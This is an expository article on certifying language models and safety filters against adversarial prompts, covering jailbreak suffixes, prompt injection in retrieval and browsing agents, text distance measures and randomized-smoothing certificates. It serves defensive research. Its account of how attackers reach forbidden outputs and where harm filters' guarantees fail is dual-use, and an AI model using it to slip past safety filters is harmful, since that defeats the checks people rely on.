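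Wolf and colleagues suggest that capping prompt length might serve as a guardrail. Their formula gives a length at which some bad prompt must exist, but shorter bad prompts may exist too. A cap below that length would therefore stop this particular attack without proving the model safe.

### What a prompt can reach

Control theorists have studied prompts from the user's side, treating the prompt as the control input u because the user wants to steer the model. A defender would treat the same prompt as the disturbance w. Both analyses center on the *reachable set*, the set of all outputs that allowed prompts can produce.

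Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on this set for self-attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. They measure how much of the layer's output for the fixed text alone points away from the target output. Each prompt token can cancel at most an amount c of this, where c depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed token vector. If the fixed text contributes 12 units in the wrong direction and c is 2, no prompt of up to five tokens can produce the target. This certificate covers every such short prompt at once. But it applies to only one layer, while a language model has dozens, and the limit on how much the prompt can cancel rises with each added token.

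In experiments on whole models, they took 5,000 snippets of Wikipedia text and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a snippet, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the article, they succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. When they picked tokens evenly from the model's whole ranking, they succeeded 46 percent of the time on Falcon-7b, and some of the least likely tokens became the top prediction with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. The other 54 percent may be reachable too, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. The tests covered only single tokens on models from 2023, but they show that a low probability before the attack offers little protection.

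Sampling can bound the reachable set from the other side. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) calculate how many random inputs a tester needs in order to see every outcome that has at least a given probability. With two outcomes, safe and unsafe, 368 inputs are enough to reveal every outcome with a probability of 1 percent or more, at 95 percent confidence. The result needs no assumptions about how the model works, but it holds only for the distribution from which the tester draws the inputs, and an attacker doesn't draw at random. If exactly one ten-token prompt is a jailbreak and the tester samples evenly from all ten-token prompts, the formula requires more samples than there are prompts.

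Cheng and colleagues also found that ordinary instructions often control models poorly. They asked three small models for stories at a set level of formality and gave feedback over five turns. None of the models could reliably cover the full range of formality without examples in the request, but two could when given five examples. These results provide little evidence about safety, because asking for a slightly more formal story is different from searching for the worst possible prompt.

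*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that for almost all parameter settings, a modern transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can produce any output vector if given the right input vector. This is because each block adds a bounded correction to its input. In one dimension, suppose the output is x + h(x), where h is continuous and stays between −3 and 3, and the target is 10. The output is at most 10 at x = 7 and at least 10 at x = 13, so some x from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10. A fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many dimensions.

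In a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab got GPT-2 to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was released. However, in their theorem the attacker can choose any list of numbers as input, while a chat user can send only tokens, each with its own fixed vector. They state that the theorem does not directly apply to prompts, and that an attacker may not be able to find an input even if it exists. The theorem is more relevant to robots that act on continuous sensor readings. But the required input may be far larger than any sensor can deliver, so limiting the input's size could restore some protection.

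### What limits the attacker in four deployments

A spammer writes each email from scratch and has no original to stay close to. But readers must still be able to understand the offer and respond. Each deliberate misspelling that helps the message past the filter also puts off some readers, so economics roughly limits how many the spammer can use. Gilmer and colleagues exempt from their criticism some earlier spam research that limited how many features of a message the attacker could change, because it gave a realistic justification for the limit. The economic limit can loosen if sending email becomes cheaper, because the spammer can then make do with fewer readers and accept uglier messages.

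The user of a public chatbot can write anything, so the only firm limits are those the software enforces. It can cap the length of a message, keep the user from controlling the system prompt and close an account after suspicious requests. Limiting the number of attempts helps if the attacker relies on trial and error. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 5 percent after five attempts and about 99 percent after 500. Such a limit helps much less against a jailbreak that someone else has already published. If the developer releases the model's weights, an attacker can run the model privately without any of these limits and can retrain it to stop refusing.

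Rando and colleagues call the attacker in a prompt injection unbounded. This is true of the wording, but when an assistant answers questions using passages it looks up in a document collection, the amount and position of the attacker's text can still have firm limits. Suppose the software passes five passages of 200 tokens each to the model, and access rules ensure that at most one of them came from an outsider. The attacker then controls at most 200 of the 1,000 tokens, and the rest of the input is fixed. The planted passage also has to match the user's question well enough for the search to find it, although the attacker may not know the question. If outsiders can add unlimited documents, the attacker may have written all five passages.

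A browsing agent gives the attacker more freedom, because the owner of a hostile page controls everything on it and can link to further pages that continue the attack. The attacker usually cannot change the user's instruction or see the agent's intermediate steps, which makes an attack harder to refine. The safety property has to state which effects a page may have, because an agent could not do its task if it had to act the same way whatever the page contained. An agent shopping for a kettle, for example, has to respond to the price on the page. The page may therefore influence which kettle the agent buys, but it should not influence which bank account receives the money.

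## Choosing a distance and a limit for text

To certify a model around a starting prompt, a developer has to choose how to measure distance from that prompt and limit how far an attacker may move, even if the developer already knows which part of the input the attacker controls. Distance between prompts can be measured in several ways, and prompts that are close by one measure may be far apart by another.

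Adding one word to "The baby is asleep" gives "The baby is not asleep", which means the opposite. "Our infant has dozed off" means the same as the original but shares no words with it. A distance based on meaning would put the paraphrase near the original and the negation far away. Counting changed words does the reverse, because the negation takes one change and the paraphrase takes five.

### Counting changes

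The simplest method compares two texts position by position and counts the tokens that differ. It suits attacks that replace tokens, but it handles insertions badly. Adding "not" near the start of a 100-word prompt shifts every later word by one place, so almost every position counts as changed. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this count for its certificates and leaves out insertions and deletions. This restriction keeps the length of the text fixed and lets researchers mask or replace each position independently, which simplifies the calculation.

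Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Adding "not" counts as one edit wherever it occurs. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives a certificate for all three kinds of edit. In its formula, substitutions are the most damaging edits, since each one removes an original token and adds a new one. A certificate for r substitutions therefore covers every mix of r edits. Edit distance overstates the effect of rearranging text. Moving a ten-word sentence from the end of a prompt to the start can count as twenty edits, although it may not change the request.

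The unit of distance matters as well. Counted in characters, adding "not" takes four edits, including the space, but changing "now" to "not" in "The baby is now asleep" takes only one and reverses the meaning. Certificates for character edits still cover only small distances. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. It provably kept the right topic for 38.8 percent of articles under any single character edit, and for 13.9 percent under any two.

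The defender can instead fix a list of allowed synonyms for each word and let the attacker replace as many words as they like. With four synonyms for each word, a 20-word prompt has about 95 trillion permitted versions. Most of them should keep the original meaning, which the pixel limit was meant to ensure for pictures.

Software usually builds these lists. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, collected words with similar vectors, and one of their test sentences became "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles". A synonym can also be wrong in context, as when "competition" replaces "race" in "the whole race of human kind". Still, earlier studies with human readers found that such word replacements usually preserve the meaning. The larger problem is that a real attacker can use inputs the list excludes, such as misspellings or "Our infant has dozed off",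 which has a different number of words from the original.

Suffix length counts only the tokens an attacker adds after an unchanged prompt. This measure fits a well-known family of automated jailbreaks, which append about 20 tokens to a harmful request, and software that always places an outsider's text at the end. It does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or writes something before it. A limit of 20 must also cover every shorter suffix. Chen and colleagues describe a filter that deletes the last two tokens of its input. The filter withstands every two-token suffix but may fail against a one-token suffix, because it then also deletes the last token of the request.

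### One character, several tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can turn a small typo into several token edits. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 tokenizers, most of which split "capitall" into "capit" and "all". If "capital" is a single token, the extra letter causes two token edits, a substitution and an insertion. The GPT-4o tokenizer splits the typo "doctro" into two tokens and the Llama 3.2 tokenizer splits it into three, so a limit of two token edits would cover this typo for one model but not the other.

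*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured how many tokens random errors alter. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7. But when the two kinds of error altered the same number of tokens, deleting words shifted the model's internal representation about three times as far as changing characters. A token count therefore overstates the effect of typos and understates that of missing words, so it fails the engineers' condition that disturbances of equal size should do roughly equal damage.

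Tokenization also hinders attackers. Chen and colleagues built an automated search for jailbreak suffixes and made sure that the model later received exactly the tokens the search had chosen. The search succeeded on 88 percent of requests with this precaution and 9.3 percent without it, since even an extra space can change how the text splits into tokens. A certificate that measures distance in tokens may therefore cover some sequences that nobody can produce by typing.

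A defender can remove some variation from text before measuring distance. Altıntaş and colleagues tested small models that differed only in their tokenizers on questions rewritten in decorative characters, such as letters inside circles. Accuracy fell by 58 to 67 percent for 13 of the models, but by only 9 percent for the one whose tokenizer first converts such characters to ordinary ones. After this conversion, the distance between the plain and decorated versions is zero, so a certificate covers both whatever its limit. However, the conversion is irreversible and can discard meaningful formatting, such as the raised 2 in "m²".

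### When the limit is too large

A limit can be too large even if the mathematics allows it. A certificate around an input requires the model to give the same answer everywhere inside the limit, so if some inputs there have a different correct answer, the certificate guarantees mistakes.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, start with the extreme case of a classifier that gives every picture the same label. No attack can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust, but it is useless. A more realistic case is a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This removes most small changes in brightness, but it can also make a picture that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4. The researchers call this fault excessive invariance, meaning the model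 ignores changes that matter.

To find such changes, they took a picture of a digit, searched for the most similar picture of a different digit and altered the first to resemble the second. The same five researchers report fuller results in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Changing about 26 of a picture's 784 pixels was often enough, and people agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 pictures. An ordinary classifier gave the new label for 80 percent of the successful changes, while five classifiers built to be robust gave it for 27 to 58 percent.

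One digit classifier was proven to keep the same answer on 87 percent of test pictures if each pixel changed by at most 0.4 of the brightness range. On 100 pictures altered automatically within this limit, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On 50 pictures altered by hand, it agreed with them only 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct and every change stayed within the limit, but the safety property was wrong because it required the original label even for pictures that now showed a different digit.

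A smaller limit does not always solve this. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry in one photograph, and the change was numerically smaller than another that was almost invisible. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) found in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that people often thought the original and altered pictures showed different things, even when the changes were within limits that researchers commonly used.

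Chen, Ji and Evans found the same problem in text, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the models by randomly replacing words with synonyms, a method that also yields certificates. This cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT, an early language model, from 36.6 to 10.6 percent. But the training also made the models more likely to keep their old answer when a single word was replaced with its opposite. The share of unchanged answers rose from 57.5 to 63.3 percent for BERT and from 55.9 to 67.2 percent for RoBERTa, a related model. These shares probably overstate the models' errors, because an antonym does not always change the correct answer, but that applies equally before and after training and does not explain the rise.

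The trade-off is partial. Also training BERT to separate sentences from their antonym versions made both kinds of attack less successful than they were with ordinary training, at about the same accuracy. Antonym attacks succeeded 34.3 percent of the time and synonym attacks 25.7 percent. But the synonym rate is more than twice the 10.6 percent achieved by training on synonyms alone.

### A ceiling for harmful requests

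Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how large a meaningful certified radius can be. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information someone would have to remove to make a harmful request harmless. Then at least one harmless prompt lies at distance K. A perfect judge would change its answer there, so the largest radius R within which every prompt deserves the label "harmful" satisfies

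R ≤ K − 1

If the harm depends on an action and a target, and replacing both removes the harm, then K = 2 and the radius can be at most 1.

The ceiling can even be zero, as with the question about breaking into a neighbour's house. Replacing "neighbour's" with "own" makes the question legitimate, so K, counted in words, is 1.

The researchers estimated K themselves for 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. The ceiling averaged 2.12 tokens. Repeating each request five times raised it to 14.60, because an editor would have to remove the harmful meaning from every copy. The ceiling depends on how often the harmful purpose appears in a prompt, so even a long prompt can have a low ceiling if its harmful meaning depends on a single word.

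A real filter can have a certified radius above the ceiling if it disagrees with the perfect judge. In one set-up, where GPT-4o filled in randomly masked words before the filter read the text, the average certified radius was 2.76. GPT-4o could reconstruct a harmful-looking request even after the key words had been masked. If the estimates of K are right, the extra radius proves that the filter labels some harmless prompts as harmful, and it does not add safety.

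Too large a limit causes false alarms if the certificate guarantees that harmful prompts stay labelled harmful, and would let attacks through if it guarantees that harmless prompts stay labelled harmless. How much the false alarms matter depends on who sends the prompts. Some people who ask how to get into a house are locked out of their own, and a false alarm would deny them help.

The downside is less clear for suffixes. A requirement that a harmful request stay labelled harmful after any twenty tokens are added covers whole sentences as well as gibberish. Chen and colleagues point out that adding the four tokens of "Do not answer this" can make it reasonable to label a harmful request benign. That would limit suffixes to three tokens. But few people have a legitimate reason to write such a prompt, so a filter that blocks it does little harm.

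### Would a semantic distance help?

Another option is to compare texts by meaning, using their embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model, and texts with similar content usually have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with 1 meaning they are the same. By this measure, a paraphrase can be close to the original without sharing any words.

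Embedding similarity handles negation poorly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost equivalent. One embedding model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of nine models, eight placed the negation closer than the paraphrase and one had a tie.

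The models did better on a larger collection than on this single example. Among pairs that people rated as very similar, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77 percent of cases. This may be good enough for a search engine, but an error rate of almost a quarter is far too high for a worst-case guarantee. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found the same problem in two models of a newer kind, which match descriptions to sounds. Both placed the affirmative description at least as close to its negation as to a paraphrase.

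An embedding may contain information about negation even when that information has little effect on the similarity score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that in models linking text and images, adding "not" moves the embedding by about 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. Cao used a similar idea to improve the similarity score by giving more weight to the components that best separate negations from paraphrases. The new weights are only for tasks where negation matters. Topic searches still use the old weights, because a text about white horses and a text denying that a horse is white share a topic. So there is no single correct distance between two texts, even within one embedding model.

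Tramèr and colleagues show why a better similarity score is unlikely to solve the problem of choosing a distance for text. They call a distance aligned with the correct labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Suppose a developer had such a distance for harmfulness, along with one harmful prompt and one harmless prompt. The developer could then classify any new prompt correctly by checking which of the two it is closer to. Building the distance is therefore at least as hard as building a perfect harm filter.

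Alignment is also a stranger requirement than similarity of meaning. It would require the question about breaking into a neighbour's house to be closer to a request for a computer virus than to the same question about one's own house, which should not be true under an ordinary measure of meaning.

The theorem rules out a shortcut to perfect alignment, but approximations can still be useful. A developer can use embeddings to collect paraphrases for testing, or to draft a synonym list that people then correct. However, a certificate stated in embedding distance inherits every error of the embedding model, and an attacker can search for texts that the model gets wrong, so the problem has mostly moved from the filter to the embedding model.

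### Choosing in practice

The following order lets a developer discover a bad choice before paying for the certificate.

1. Start from what the attacker can do. Character edits suit typos and disguised spellings, and suffix length suits text that software always places at the end. A synonym list fits only if something really confines the attacker to it. The choice has gone wrong if a change that costs the attacker nothing, such as an extra space, uses up most of the budget.

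2. Convert the text to a standard form before measuring. Two prompts that look identical on the screen should then be at distance zero. If people start complaining that formulas or names in other alphabets no longer work, the conversion removes too much.

3. Test the distance on pairs. For each of a sample of prompts, write one paraphrase and one small edit that changes the correct answer. If the edit is closer than the paraphrase, the distance does not follow the labels. Every distance described here will fail on some prompts, so the purpose is to find out where and by how much.

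4. Look for the smallest change that alters the correct answer, and keep the limit below it. This has to happen for each prompt, because an average hides the low ceilings. With an average of 2.12, a common limit of two tokens is already too large for any request with K = 2. Jacobsen and colleagues likewise warn that one radius may not suit all the data. A limit is too large if people give a new label to inputs inside it, or if a certified radius exceeds the ceiling.

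5. Compare the limit with the attacks it is meant to stop. The limit is too small if known attacks lie outside it. Sometimes no limit passes both this check and the previous one. The automated suffixes in the tests by Chen and colleagues are 20 tokens long, while four tokens can be enough to make a request harmless. The developer then has to accept some false alarms, choose a different distance, or use software to restrict what the attacker can send.

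## Computing a certificate by random smoothing

Once a developer has chosen a distance and a limit, someone has to prove that the model gives the same answer for every input inside the limit. The proof for the heated room took a few lines of arithmetic. A language model does billions of operations for each token, so nobody can do the proof by hand. Researchers can trace the limit through the network layer by layer, or they can run the network on many randomly altered inputs and reason only from the results. Most certificates for large language models use random alterations.

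### Tracing a range through every layer

Interval bound propagation begins with a range for each number in the input. For each layer of the network, it then computes a range guaranteed to contain each output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the certificate holds with certainty.

The computed ranges usually grow much faster than the true ones, because interval arithmetic treats numbers as independent even when they come from the same input. Suppose u and v both lie between −1 and 1, and a layer turns them into u + v and u − v. Each output then lies between −2 and 2. A second identical layer produces 2u and 2v, which also lie between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. After 20 such layers, the computed range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one, which is rarely narrow enough to rule out any label.

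Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) review the remedies in *Position*. Tighter methods track some of the dependencies, and special training can keep the ranges narrow. But the developer then has to design and train the network with the certificate in mind, and these methods take too much time and memory for complex architectures or inputs with very many dimensions.

Language models add two difficulties. Outsiders cannot trace ranges through a model such as GPT-4o, because OpenAI does not publish its parameters. Text is also discrete, so the starting range has to cover the vectors of every word the attacker may substitute. Researchers did this in 2019 for small text classifiers using lists of synonyms, but the method has not scaled to large models.

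### From noise to a radius

Random smoothing ignores the network's internals. It replaces the original model with a vote of the same model over many noisy copies of the input. A small change to the input barely changes the whole collection of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how much it can change for Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, apply their procedure to models that answer questions about pictures:

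1. Add random noise to every pixel value. The developer chooses its standard deviation, σ.
2. Run the model on n noisy copies and count how many receive the most common label.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the true share of noisy copies with that label. If p is below one half, give no certificate.
4. Convert p into the certified radius, the distance within which the vote provably keeps its label:

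R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99, this point is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values.

The formula describes the worst model that could have produced the vote. With p = 0.99, up to 1 percent of the noisy copies get a different label. In the worst case, these all lie beyond a flat boundary 1.16 away from the picture, in the direction the attacker moves it. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the share of votes for the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts a point on the curve back into a share. After a move of 0.5, the share is still 91 percent. After a move of 1.16, the picture is on the boundary and the share is 50 percent,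 because half of the noisy copies fall on the other side.

The number of noisy copies matters because p has to be estimated from a finite sample. If 99 of 100 votes match, they show with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least 0.911, which gives a radius of 0.67 when σ = 0.5. With the same σ and confidence level, 990 matching votes out of 1,000 give a radius of 0.99, and 9,900 out of 10,000 give 1.11. Even if every vote matches, the radius can't exceed 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 or 1.60 with 10,000.

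The certificate covers the vote, not the original model, so a developer who wants the protection has to run the vote on real inputs too. It proves only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues point out that an input an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, which then protects the wrong label. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certified radii can use them to rule out areas to search.

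They conclude that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". The warning is fair for anyone who computes a radius for a live input whose correct label is unknown, but it applies less to a tester who starts from a request known to be harmful.

### A radius spread over many pixels

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 may sound large, but it is a budget for the whole picture. An attacker could use it to turn one pixel value from 0 to 1, which is a distance of 1, but not two, which is a distance of 1.41. A common picture size is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. An attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only

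1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

This is less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The common limit of 8/255 for every value corresponds to a distance of about 12.2, more than ten times the radius. To certify that limit with p = 0.99, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of 5.2, five times the range from black to white.

The same radius allows a larger change to each value in a small picture. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each may change by 0.021, or about 5/255. Enlarging the picture to 224 by 224 makes the limit for each value seven times smaller if the noise stays the same.

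Larger pictures can tolerate more noise, which partly makes up for this. If a model averaged each block of 7 by 7 pixels, the noise would become seven times weaker, so the developer could use seven times as much noise and keep the limit at 0.021. Even in this best case, the limit is still below 8/255.

### Hiding words instead of blurring pixels

A text token can't be changed by a small numerical amount, such as the 0.003 that might be added to a pixel. Random smoothing can instead mask tokens, replacing each one with a blank symbol with probability β.

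Suppose the noise masks each token with a probability of 70 percent, and a harm filter flags 99 percent of the noisy copies of a harmful request. If an attacker substitutes one token, the noise hides it in 70 percent of the copies, and these are the same as before the attack. The new token is visible in the other 30 percent, and the filter might flag none of them. The flagged share can therefore fall by at most 30 percentage points, so the filter still flags at least 69 percent of the copies.

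If the attacker substitutes d tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability β^d. The same argument gives the bound in Chen and colleagues:

p_adv ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

where p is the share of copies that the filter flags before the attack and p_adv is the share it flags afterwards. If the system blocks a prompt whenever the share is at least a threshold τ, the certificate holds as long as

β^d ≥ 1 − p + τ

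With p = 0.99 and a threshold of one half, the right-hand side is 0.51. Masking 90 percent of the tokens certifies six substitutions, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. Masking 70 percent certifies one, and masking 50 percent certifies none.

However, p is unlikely to stay at 0.99 when the noise masks 90 percent of the tokens. If each word is one token, "how do I break into my neighbour's house" has eight tokens, and the noise would mask all of them in 43 percent of the copies. To flag 99 percent of the copies, a filter would have to flag blank text.

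Chen and colleagues make this limit precise using K, the smallest number of tokens whose removal makes a request harmless. The noise masks all K of them with probability β^K, and a sensible filter flags none of the resulting copies, so p is at most 1 − β^K. A certificate then requires β^d ≥ β^K + τ, so d must be smaller than K, the same limit that already followed from the meaning of the request.

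A threshold of one half is even more restrictive. For a request with K = 2, certifying one substitution would require β − β² to be at least 0.5, but its maximum is 0.25. Only requests with K of 5 or more can have even one certified substitution, whatever share of the tokens the noise masks. The developer therefore has to use a much lower threshold for short harmful requests.

The masking bound also makes it easy to check published results. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, mask 30 percent of the tokens, take a majority vote and report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens. But a single substituted token is visible in 70 percent of the copies, so the bound guarantees at most 30 percent of the vote, which is not a majority. Their own proof also implies that the method certifies no substitutions. The printed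 theorem uses a weaker condition than the one they derive, but even the weaker condition would allow only about seven substitutions, so the reported radius has no valid proof.

### A packing problem for any kind of noise

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to other kinds of noise by treating it as a knapsack problem, a puzzle about which items to pack in a bag. Each possible noisy copy of the prompt is an item. Its weight is the probability that the noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of producing it from the attacked prompt.

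The tester knows only that the filter flags a share p of the random copies before the attack. The worst possible filter that fits this fact is the one that flags the smallest share after the attack. To find it, the tester sorts the possible copies by their probability after the attack divided by their probability before it, then counts copies as flagged, starting from the lowest ratio, until their total probability before the attack reaches p.

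With masking, the attacked prompt can never produce a copy that shows an original token at an altered position. These copies have total probability 1 − β^d under the original prompt. Every other copy is equally likely under both prompts. To find the worst case, we assign the original answer to the first group of copies, then to the others, stopping when their total probability under the original prompt reaches p. This gives the masking bound. With Gaussian noise, the same procedure puts all the copies that receive the original answer on one side of a flat boundary and gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

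Chen and colleagues also use noise that replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. For the same p and the noise levels they use, this noise never certifies less than masking. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows and is small with tens of thousands of tokens.

The filters tested were ordinary language models with a system prompt for classifying requests. On 50 requests from AdvBench, with 10 percent of the tokens randomly replaced, the GPT-4o filter had an average certified radius of 2.02 substitutions anywhere in the prompt, just below the average ceiling of 2.12 for these requests. The filter built on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, had an average radius of 1.02.

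In a second setting, meant for suffix attacks, the Llama-3-8B filter reached 6.41. The first ten tokens of the request stay fixed and free of noise. Twenty copies of a padding string follow the request, and the noise replaces 25 percent of the tokens after the tenth. The 6.41 is a number of substitutions within this padded stretch, so it does not mean that the filter withstands every suffix of six tokens.

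Both averages depend on a very low threshold. The filter blocks a prompt if at least 0.0046 percent of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, look harmful. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10 percent for attacks anywhere in the prompt, the average radius fell to zero. This follows from the masking formula. If the noise masks 10 percent of the tokens, certifying a prompt against one substitution requires 0.1 ≥ 1 − p + 0.1. That holds only if p is exactly 1, which cannot be established from a finite sample.

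The formula also gives the largest radius possible under the test settings, which is reached when the filter flags all of the million copies used for each prompt. The table compares this maximum with the averages for masking in the suffix setting.

| Share of tokens masked | Largest possible radius | Average radius, Llama-3-8B filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3.87 |
| 25% | 7 | 6.57 |
| 50% | 14 | 12.35 |

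The averages are close to the maximum in every row, so the radius here depends mostly on the threshold and the masking rate. This is plausible because AdvBench requests are short, and the ten fixed tokens often contain most of the request. If the noise masks everything after those ten tokens, the radius is infinite because no later text can affect the filter.

A low threshold is justified if the filter almost never mistakes noisy harmless text for harmful text. Chen and colleagues set their threshold using ordinary chat questions, but they caution that these questions don't provide an independent estimate of how often the filter would block harmless users. The 99 percent confidence level applies to each prompt's certificate separately, not to all 50 together.

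### What more knowledge of the filter could add

Chen and colleagues call their bound black-box tight, meaning that nobody can prove a better one from p alone, because some filter does exactly as badly as the bound allows. In the example with 70 percent masking, suppose a filter flags every copy in which the original word is visible and 69 out of every 70 in which it is hidden, but never a copy that shows the attacker's word. This filter flags 99 percent of copies before the attack and exactly 69 percent afterwards, and a tester who knows only the 99 percent figure cannot rule it out.

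A real filter is unlikely to behave this way, and extra measurements can rule out some of the worst cases. Suppose a filter flags 80 percent of all copies and 80 percent of those that show a particular word. Replacing that word can then remove at most 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the vote instead of 0.30, so the guarantee rises from 50 to 56 percent.

Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the vote on several related prompts and requiring the hypothetical worst-case filter to match all of them. This should give stronger certificates, but simple sorting may no longer solve the packing problem. A proven limit on how quickly the filter's score can change would also help. Another option is to assume that the filter answers only yes or no, but the exact calculation can then take exponential time.

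The noise could also be designed to avoid masking the words that matter most. It currently masks every token with the same probability, which makes the certified radius for long prompts much smaller than it could be. For the requests that Chen and colleagues repeated five times, the average radius with 25 percent masking was only 6.84, compared with an upper limit of 14.60. Proving tight certificates for noise that depends on the words is still an open problem.

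### Pictures and text together

Many chatbots accept pictures as well as text, and a picture and a caption can be harmless separately but hateful together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate certificates for the picture and the text do not certify the pair. Suppose the filter flags 80 percent of noisy copies of a hateful pair, and an attack on either part can remove 25 percentage points. Either attack alone leaves a majority of 55 percent, but both together could leave only 30 percent.

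Their theorem solves a single packing problem for both parts. If the text noise is masking and the picture noise is Gaussian, it reduces to

p_adv ≥ β^d Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ), with q = (p − (1 − β^d)) / β^d

where ε is the distance the attacker moves the picture. The calculation first removes every vote from copies in which an altered token is visible, as before. The remaining copies contain a share q of flagged ones, and the change to the picture then lowers this share in the same way as in the Gaussian formula.

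With p = 0.99, σ = 0.5, 90 percent masking and a threshold of one half, the text alone is certified against six substitutions and the picture alone to a radius of 1.16. If the attacker may change both, the certified picture radius falls to 1.07 with one substitution, 0.86 with three and 0.26 with six.

Delattre and colleagues used random replacement instead of masking to test LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for pictures with text, on memes that it classified as unsafe only when picture and text were combined. Over 100 memes, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 suffix tokens, compared with 3.26 for text alone. The average picture radius was 3.76 with one attacked token, compared with 3.99 for the picture alone. The joint certificate was much weaker for substitutions anywhere in the text, covering an average of 0.33 tokens instead of 1.02.

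The radii for pictures are large mainly because they are computed with the same low threshold that Chen and colleagues used. For a threshold τ other than one half, the Gaussian formula becomes R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With σ = 1, a meme that the filter flags in only half of the noisy copies has a radius of 3.9.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) selects tokens at random and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, so the certificate depends on both how many tokens the attacker changes and how far their embeddings move. This distinguishes between small and large substitutions instead of counting them all equally. But a small movement can still change the meaning a lot, as the embeddings of negated sentences showed.

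### Synonyms and clustering

The number of certified substitutions also grows if the model votes more consistently on noisy text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to shorten the text to its most important words. It then replaces some of these with synonyms at random, groups the resulting versions by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group.

With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. An earlier method, in which a language model fills in masked words, reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92 on the same shortened texts. More than half of each gain remained when Wang and colleagues left out the clustering. Taking synonyms mostly from a word list made the process about 6.8 times faster than having a language model write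 the replacements.

These radii are open to doubt for two reasons. They count changes to the shortened text, but changing one word in the user's text could alter which words the shortening step keeps. The formula also multiplies the possible loss of votes by a factor γ between 0 and 1, similar to the 0.8 in the example above, and the main text does not give its value.

Replacing words with synonyms creates a further problem, because the available synonyms depend on the word being replaced. An attacker who changes the word also changes which synonyms the noise can draw, whereas masking hides the word completely. The loss of votes could therefore be larger than with masking, but γ can only make the calculated loss smaller, so the results are safer to treat as estimates than as certificates.

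### The cost in model calls

Every noisy copy requires a run of the model. Chen and colleagues used a million copies for each prompt, or 50 million for each combination of filter and noise. When they recalculated a set of results as if they had used 10,000 copies, the average radius for masking fell from 1.64 to 1.39. With 10 percent masking, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies cannot certify four substitutions, because it proves only that p is at least 99.95 percent and the formula requires slightly more.

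Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 copies, which took about 500 seconds per input on one H100, a high-end AI chip. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average radius for pictures from 2.07 to 1.55.

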